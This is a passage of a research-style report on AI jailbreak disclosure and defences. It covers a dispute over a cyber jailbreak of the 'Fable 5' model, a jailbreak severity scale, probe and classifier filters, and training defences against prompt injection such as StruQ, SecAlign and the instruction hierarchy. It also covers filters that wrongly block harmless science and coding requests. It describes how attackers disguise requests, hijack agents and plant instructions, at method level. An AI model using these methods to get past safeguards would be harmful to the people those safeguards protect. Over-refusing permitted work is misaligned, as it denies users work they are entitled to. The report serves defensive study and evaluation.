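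About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter shows that many defenders valued the model, but it doesn't confirm Moussouris's reading, because she appears to have been the only outside expert who had seen the report. Kahn cites an Axios source who said that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her as a reviewer might have helped bring on the order.

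### What remains secret

Neither Amazon's report nor the government's evidence has been published. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for their suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, but Axios reported only that those companies had called officials.

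The public also doesn't know when Amazon told Anthropic. Moussouris's account implies that Anthropic had the report before the order, but not how long before. Amazon called the government two days after the model's release. Unless Amazon had tested the model before its release, Anthropic had at most those two days to respond, compared with the 30 to 90 days that finders usually allow.

Amazon kept the technique from the public, as coordinated disclosure requires. But it took the unusual step, before the vendor had produced a fix, of telling an authority with the power to shut the product down. That could be justified if attackers were already using the jailbreak, which is why the missing evidence about China matters. Otherwise it sets a poor precedent. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the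 government about their models. Companies might also become less willing to let partners test their models if a partner's report can lead to a shutdown within a day.

### The new classifier and its price

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

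Anthropic already set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these extra blocks the safety margin, and had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests within the margin, but not the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding a minor jailbreak. In its published rules, it classes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as "low-risk dual use", which it would mostly like to allow but still often blocks.

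Even at a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors use of the model and keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. For easy vulnerabilities like these, the fix may therefore do little more than change which model finds them. The fix is more useful if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that only Fable 5 has.

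The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure, but because attacks are rare, the classifier could block far more harmless requests than attacks even with a low error rate. If one coding request in 10,000 were an attack and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of the others, it would block about 50 more harmless requests for each attack it stopped. Resilient Cyber's writer triggered Fable 5's classifiers just by asking it for recent literature on jailbreaks.

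Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic's attempt did make it worse for defence. Anthropic has blocked one way of reaching the ability without removing it, much as OpenAI did when it filtered the repetitive prompts that made ChatGPT produce its training data.

Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber also credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim that CAISI had done so. If Anthropic describes CAISI's view correctly, the Commerce Department's own experts thought highly of even the old safeguards, which the department had considered inadequate.

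Security professionals can now avoid some of the blocks by proving who they are. Since October 6, 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work such as confirming vulnerabilities, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Only organisations can get the levels that allow penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits. The US government helps review applications for the highest level, which covers systems such as power grids. The program is better targeted than a classifier that treats every user alike, but hobbyists have to provide a government ID, and individuals still can't get access for offensive research.

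### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Days after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it scores each one on four axes:

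| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
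| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain *G* is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer adds *G* to the scores for breadth (*B*), ease of weaponisation (*W*) and discoverability (*D*), and the total determines a provisional level:

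provisional level = band(*G* + *B* + *W* + *D*)

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack would be CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A jailbreak that produced a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials would be CJS-0.

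Scorers may raise the provisional level if they think the total understates the danger, but they may never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in its own right, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; nobody can mitigate the jailbreak soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

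Some such rule is necessary because the scale adds the scores. A jailbreak that gives attackers a small advantage but is broad, easy to use and public can have a higher total than one that gives experts a huge advantage but is narrow, laborious and secret. The second could still be more dangerous in the hands of a capable government. Because the rule works in only one direction, it also prevents a company from lowering an embarrassing total after calculating it, but the company can still choose low scores on the individual axes.

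Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging program built into a vast number of other applications. It became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then, when no other tool could, would have scored high for capability gain. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero, because every vulnerability scanner can now detect Log4Shell.

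By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right that weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic designed the scale after the dispute, and its most important axis favours the company's side. The axis is still sensible, because taking a model offline protects few people if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

Scorers have to compare each jailbreak with what other models will do, so its severity score depends on the developers with the weakest safeguards. If a rival releases a powerful model without protections, jailbreaks of Fable 5 get lower severity scores, even though attackers as a whole are better equipped than before. The scale can help a company decide which reports to deal with first, but it is a poor guide to the total danger AI models pose.

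The discoverability score creates a different problem for researchers. It is lowest when a trusted finder keeps the technique confidential and highest when the technique is public. This is a reasonable measure of immediate risk, but it means that publishing the technique raises the jailbreak's official severity, and a company could use that to argue that researchers should stay silent permanently. Researchers could answer that argument by publishing the finding and its score without the technique.

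Resilient Cyber compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. For years US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, although the scores do not reflect whether attackers are using a vulnerability or can reach the affected machine. The government has since replaced that approach. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

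### The CNAS proposal

Ben Hayum of CNAS published a different set of axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. His "unlocks" axis measures how dangerous the material released by the jailbreak is. It resembles capability gain and also gives a low rating to help available elsewhere. "Universality" resembles breadth but also covers subjects other than hacking, such as biological weapons. "Diffusion" measures how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, so it covers roughly what Anthropic divides between discoverability and ease of weaponisation.

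The remaining axis, "depth", has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for one answer, those that last through a conversation, and those that hold while the model works for a long time as an agent. This is an improvement, because a single answer may help an attacker with one step, but an agent that stays jailbroken could carry out a whole attack. But CNAS provides no scores or levels, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about whether a jailbreak was serious.

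CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a standing process for handling reports of new jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each attack and its variants and test them on models from across the industry. They would then assess the severity, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure. Both agencies would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

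The government would match its response to the risk. It could call for a patch, broader changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, at the extreme, an end to public access. It could also help likely targets protect themselves. If such a process had existed in June, officials could have found out whether other models produced the same results before acting, instead of reviewing the evidence with Anthropic afterwards.

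### Who would do the scoring

Anthropic's draft does not assign the scoring to an independent body, and the company intends to use the scale to calibrate its own responses. Anthropic is best placed to rerun an attack and look for signs of misuse, but it also benefits from low scores. Resilient Cyber likens the arrangement to software vendors running their own scoring systems. The curl maintainers also rate their own bugs, but anyone who disagrees can read the code, while outsiders cannot inspect Fable 5's classifiers.

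The risk of bias is greatest for capability gain, because a score of zero ends the assessment. The score depends on which other models the scorer tests, which tasks it gives them and how hard it tries to get an answer. In the Amazon case, Anthropic made these choices itself. Involving the partners reduces the risk of bias only a little, because Amazon found the jailbreak, invests in Anthropic and is helping to draft the scale.

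Resilient Cyber's writer would rather see the work move to an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance and is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but they share the work with people from government agencies, a bank and a university.

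The CNAS process would move scoring from the companies to the government, which was not neutral in this case. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the military every lawful use of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. CAISI is part of the department that issued the export order. Its engineers might score a jailbreak fairly and their superiors might still ignore the result. CNAS accepts that its process would only inform the government's decisions.

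The power to authorise disclosure should also worry academics. CNAS sets no deadline for a decision and does not say what would happen if a researcher published without permission. A 90-day embargo protects the finder as well as the vendor, because the finder knows when it will end. Under the CNAS process, a finding that embarrassed the government or a favoured company could stay secret indefinitely.

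Both proposals would be more trustworthy if the scorer had to publish the score on each axis and name the models used for comparison. This would reveal almost nothing about the technique and would let other laboratories repeat the comparison. Nobody outside the companies and the government could do that with Amazon's report.

### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened its unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, with no NDA required. It said it was also creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It makes no comparable promise for less severe jailbreaks.

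Finders can use Anthropic's list of what its classifiers should block to judge whether a report is worth sending. Anthropic wants to know if Fable 5 can be made to write malware or to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot. It does not consider it a security problem if someone gets the model to reveal its standing instructions, which the company publishes itself. Finders who have run the same task on other models can explain in their first message whether Fable 5 adds any capability, which should make it harder for the company to dismiss a serious report as routine.

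Anthropic has asked for criticism of the scale and expects to revise it. But in its announcements of the scale and the programme, it did not commit to publishing how many reports it receives or what scores it gives them. Finders are free to publish their own scores, and if these differ from Anthropic's, the scores would at least show which axis the two sides disagree on.

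## From academic research to filters on deployed models

In June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique. It is one of a series of filters that the company has described in published papers since early 2025. Google and OpenAI run similar filters. All three companies now rely partly on probes, a tool that academics proposed in 2016 for a different purpose.

### Reading a model's internal states

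As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the text is harmful:

*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

Here **x** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (1, −0.5, 2) and *b* = −2, the total is 2 + 0.5 + 1 − 2 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82. Engineers train the probe without changing the model. They collect examples labelled harmful or harmless, then adjust **w** and *b* until the probe's outputs match the labels.

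In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed using linear classifiers, called probes, to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. They found that probes on deeper layers were better at telling categories apart. They also used probes to find problems in some networks that the usual error figures did not show.

Companies became interested in probes as filters largely because probes need so little computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the multiplication. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. Reading all of them takes about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, takes about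 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first filters, which were two separate language models rather than probes. One checked the user's prompt and the other checked the answer. The "constitution" was a list of plain-language rules about what to allow, such as high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model used these rules to write thousands of example prompts and answers. Other programs translated and reworded the examples and added known jailbreaks, and the classifiers were trained on the results.

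Sharma and colleagues also explain what a filter must do before a company can deploy it. It must stop universal jailbreaks, add little cost or delay, rarely block harmless requests, and work while the answer is still streaming. Engineers must also be able to update it when new attacks or dangers appear, which they can do here by editing the constitution and generating new examples.

Their first prototype was designed to resist jailbreaks, even at the expense of more false alarms. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of them got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. A bug in the serving software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised an alarm, explained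 one report that had seemed to succeed. The prototype also refused many more requests than later versions did.

Anthropic then trained a more practical version and ran automated tests on it. This version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more computing and raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. These figures are for a different system from the one people had spent 3,000 hours attacking, though the two are often reported together. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

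### Gemini and very long inputs

A filter also has to work on inputs unlike those in its training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in probes that Google DeepMind's engineers built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The engineers had trained the probes on short prompts, but users can give Gemini about a million tokens at once, such as the code of several whole programs.

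The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

*f* = (**w** · **x**₁ + **w** · **x**₂ + … + **w** · **x**ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a probe scores every token in a prompt and flags the prompt if the average is above zero. A harmful request contains 50 tokens that score +4 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (50 × 4 − 150) / 200 = +0.25, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

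The engineers could use only the highest-scoring tokens instead, but a very long harmless prompt is likely to contain a few that score high by chance. The probe they chose for further tests takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. A short harmful passage then still stands out, while a single odd token matters less. These are some of their results, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, doing the same job for comparison:

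| Filter | Attacks missed in short inputs | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on ordinary long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Chosen probe, ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Training costs matter after deployment too, because engineers may have to retrain a filter each time somebody reports a new attack.

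To compare filters overall, Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. By this measure, the chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, slightly worse than Flash's 2.04%, but at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones (about 8% of the total) to Flash, produced fewer errors than either filter alone, although the margins of error were wide.

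Google used these findings to put probes into the public version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the probes do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. When another model rewrote attacks to disguise them, the chosen probe missed 42.46% of them, about twice as many as Flash did.

Anthropic is more optimistic and argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its final answer. Its probe did better in tests, letting through only about 1.4% of a collection of known jailbreaks. But the two results are hard to compare, because Anthropic's probe reads every layer and follows both the prompt and the answer, while Google's reads one layer and only the prompt. The tests also covered different subjects. Anthropic's covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google's covered cybersecurity,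 where harmless requests are especially easy to confuse with harmful ones.

### Anthropic's second generation

Attackers had learned to get past Anthropic's classifiers by disguising harmful material so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked suspicious by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

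Next they reduced the cost by adding a smaller classifier that checks everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total. In the final version, a linear probe does this first check instead. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. A request that the probe wrongly flags gets a second check, so engineers can make the probe very sensitive without annoying many users.

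The probe has to judge every token as it streams, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for that paragraph. To solve this, Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight during training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd score would not stop an answer.

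They tested each version by paying people to attack it, using eight questions about these weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
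| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly uses much less compute than the first generation. If the first generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, and the new system uses 3.5% of that extra compute, it adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

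The evidence that the final version is also the hardest to break is much weaker. People attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours and found only one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But if it were no stronger than the two-stage version without a probe, they would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability with that much testing. If it were as strong as the oldest version in the table, the chance would be about 12%. Expert testers outside the bounty used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe.

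*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic's researchers posted in January 2026, describes a system that includes a probe. The paper's abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted it, still describes an earlier two-stage version without one.

### Who gets the false alarms

Small differences in the refusal rate affect many people. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and nearly all of them are harmless:

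- At the 0.38% reported in 2025, the filter would block 380,000 requests a day.
- At the 0.05% of the final version, it would block 50,000.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop. The improvement looks smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' table, where their rebuilt version of the older system refused 0.073% of requests, or 73,000 a day. The two-stage version without a probe would block only 36,000. On these figures, Anthropic accepted 14,000 more refusals a day in exchange for an eightfold cut in computing. All these counts may include some real attacks, so the number of harmless requests blocked may be a little lower. Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate over one month by running the filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything.

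An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. If 1% of requests came from professional chemists and biologists and all the false alarms fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the filter blocked one in twenty of their requests. This is a real concern with probes, because Cunningham and colleagues found that theirs flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

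Fable 5 shows how far a company may go to restrict a model it considers dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests, reported by SC Media, attempts to get past the safeguards on simple hacking tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. But the filters also caught so many ordinary science questions that Fable 5's score on a graduate-level test fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the model's successor, cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

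With GPT-5.6, OpenAI expanded its protections against cyberattacks to include classifiers that read activations, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

### Testing with government institutes

Companies update these filters after someone finds an attack. Anthropic says it can generate artificial jailbreaks that resemble a reported one and train a new classifier on them. This should block close variants as well as the original, though not necessarily an attack that works differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, do much of the most detailed testing, under voluntary agreements with companies.

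Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what both institutes found in successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic patched prompt injections that had got past the early classifiers and improved its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper problem, so the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. Anthropic doesn't name the new design, but the exchange classifier it described four months later addresses the same kind of weakness.

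OpenAI went through a similar cycle with AISI from May to August 2025, before and during the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) mentions more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by retraining its classifiers and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or changing the product itself. The product changes addressed flaws that let harmful material get in or out without passing through the filters, which a better classifier would not have fixed, as with the bug in Anthropic's prototype.

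CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was closer to ordinary security research. CAISI found two software vulnerabilities that looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and about half the time it could take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The institutes get far more help than academics who report a jailbreak by e-mail. Anthropic gave them unprotected models, documents about its safeguards and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This help speeds up testing, so an attack the institutes find in hours could take an outsider much longer. OpenAI reported that by the end of the 2025 tests, AISI needed sophisticated techniques, and that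 developing an attack set off so many alarms that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing it.

Most of what the public knows about these repairs comes from the companies. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. Later results suggest that the tests still find serious weaknesses in each new model. In April 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against cyberattacks. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but The Decoder reported that AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. AISI then found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, according to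 *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's safety report by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones it received.

Repeated testing has at least become routine. OpenAI says it used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to continue the search after release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company also retries jailbreaks from earlier rounds on new models. This guards against an old weakness returning unnoticed when the company replaces a model.

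### Uneven protection

Developers publish much of this work, so competitors can copy it, but not all of them have. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, compared the safeguards of four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold. They say the weaker models could be improved with methods that other developers have already described publicly and use in their products.

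The costs are estimates for an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and the comparison left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. The estimates are therefore better evidence of the gap between developers than of what a skilled attacker would need to spend. FAR.AI has also tested Anthropic's classifiers for the company, so it is not entirely independent of the developers it compares.

Developers still have much to do before they can deploy a published method. Sharma and colleagues omitted some details of their classifiers for security reasons, and a probe trained on one model's activations will not work directly on another model. Each developer has to produce its own training examples, choose how many false alarms to accept and keep testing after release. A probe adds almost no computing cost per request, but the staff and testing needed to make it reliable cost much more. The benefit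 is also partly public, because an attacker blocked on one model can try another.

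## Academic defences that change how models are trained

Besides putting filters around a model, a company can train the model to resist an attack or keep dangerous material out of its training data. Academics publish many methods for both. A defence paper needs no embargo, and a company that uses the method doesn't have to tell anyone. Outsiders therefore know for certain that a defence reached a product only if the company says so. Otherwise they have to look for indirect evidence, such as similar designs, citations or shared staff, and often there is none.

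### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its instructions and the text it should work on as one stream. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this weakness to one in early payphones, where the tone signalling that a caller had hung up travelled over the same line as the caller's voice. A hobbyist found that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone and used it to call for free. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel.

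StruQ, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, has two parts. The first is a program that puts the instruction and the data into separate sections, marked with reserved symbols, before they reach the model. It deletes those symbols from the data so an attacker cannot fake the start of a new section. The second is a model fine-tuned on ordinary examples mixed with examples that had a stray instruction in the data section. In the latter, the correct answer ignored the stray instruction.

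The researchers tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters. Before the training, the best handwritten attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Afterwards, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. But when the researchers used the model's own weights to search for effective wording, 58% of attacks on the protected Llama model succeeded, down from 97%.

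StruQ's training shows the model only the answer it should give. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, also show it the answer it should avoid, the one that obeys the planted instruction. Let *R*_safe be the probability of the safe answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. *R*_unsafe is the same ratio for the unsafe answer. Training then minimises

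loss = −log σ(*β* log *R*_safe − *β* log *R*_unsafe)

The constant *β* controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these ratios, and σ is the function that probes use to produce a probability. If *β* is 1, the σ term equals *R*_safe / (*R*_safe + *R*_unsafe). Both ratios start at 1, so the term starts at 0.5 and the loss at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the term rises to 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, because the safe answer is always the one that responds to the original instruction.

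With this training, handwritten attacks stopped working altogether, and the strongest automated attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 8% of the time. The researchers also reported that the model remained about as useful as before.

### What the defence cost an agent

The claim about usefulness did not hold for agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on AgentDojo, in which a model uses tools such as e-mail to carry out tasks. The model completed 59.8% of the tasks without SecAlign and 6.2% with it.

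SecAlign's training examples almost always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request. When a user asked a model trained this way to change a rent payment based on a landlord's notice, it returned an empty answer.

The team moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data. It also used the model's own earlier answers as training examples, instead of answers from an outdated OpenAI model. These are some of the results, with OpenAI's GPT-5 for comparison:

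| Test | Unprotected Llama | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Successful attacks in short text tasks | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 52.6% |
| Successful attacks using the model's weights | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% | Not tested |

SecAlign's perfect security score in AgentDojo means little, because the model did almost nothing and was therefore hard to misuse. The jump to 84.5% is also misleading, because the unprotected Llama often failed to call a tool or got stuck in a loop, and the new training happened to fix this. Three other models lost one to two percentage points. GPT-5 is not directly comparable either, since it may have protections outside the model.

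Attackers who could use the weights still succeeded almost half the time. Such attacks are close to a worst case for a hosted model, but they are realistic for Meta-SecAlign because anyone can download its weights. In 2025 a large team that included one of StruQ's developers found that many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed once testers adapted their attacks to them. A low attack success rate on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Evaluators need testers who know how the defence works and can keep changing their approach, and they should report how much effort those testers made.

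The team released the protected models under licences that allow commercial use, which is good evidence that the defence is available for products. There is no clear public evidence that Meta's own assistant uses it. People who run downloaded models have a reason to choose the protected version, because a prompt injection usually harms them or their customers.

### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

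About two months after StruQ appeared, OpenAI published a similar method. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks text by its source, with the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's requests, then text from tools such as web search. A StruQ model should ignore every instruction in its data section, whereas OpenAI's model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should refuse to sell a car for $1.

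The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to many conflicting instructions as if it had never seen them. They treated any instruction on a web page as illegitimate. The model became up to 63% more robust in their main tests, and jailbreaks succeeded less often even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

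OpenAI said in July 2024 that GPT-4o mini was the first model in its API to use the method. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", reported this but doubted that the protection would be complete.

It is much less certain that StruQ influenced OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues cite it and explain how their method differs, and StruQ's developers later described the instruction hierarchy as a generalisation of their own idea. But OpenAI could easily have reached the same design without StruQ, because its chat format already used special symbols to mark where each message came from, and several other groups had proposed training models to treat outside text as data.

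In 2026 the company published a new training set for the same purpose. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a rule about sets of acceptable answers. Let *B* be the answers still allowed after the higher-ranked messages, and *C* the answers that satisfy the next message down:

- if some answers are in both *B* and *C*, only those remain allowed;
- if none are, the model ignores the lower-ranked message and keeps *B*.

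If the developer requires answers in a fixed data format and the user asks for Spanish, the model should give Spanish text in that format. If a web page then contains an instruction to use plain text, no answer can satisfy all three instructions, so the model ignores the one from the page.

A model that applied this rule literally could follow a hidden instruction to add an advertiser's link to a summary, because the instruction may not conflict with anything the developer or user wrote. The 2024 version avoided this problem by having the model reject all instructions found on web pages.

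During the new training, one model continually generated new conflicting instructions while another was trained to handle them. Short programs graded the answers because a language model judge would have been easier to fool. After training, GPT-5-Mini gave acceptable answers in 88.2% of tests against people who adapted their attacks, up from 63.8%. It became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

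These results come from an experimental version of the model, so they do not show how well any released model resists attack. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) calls this kind of training "a key part of safe deployment". This suggests that newer products use some form of it, though not necessarily this training set.

### Limiting what an agent can do

CaMeL protects an agent without retraining its model. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assumed that an attacker might always find wording that manipulates a language model, so they limited what a manipulated model could do.

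Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a contract to the address in some meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: open the notes, find the address, send the contract.
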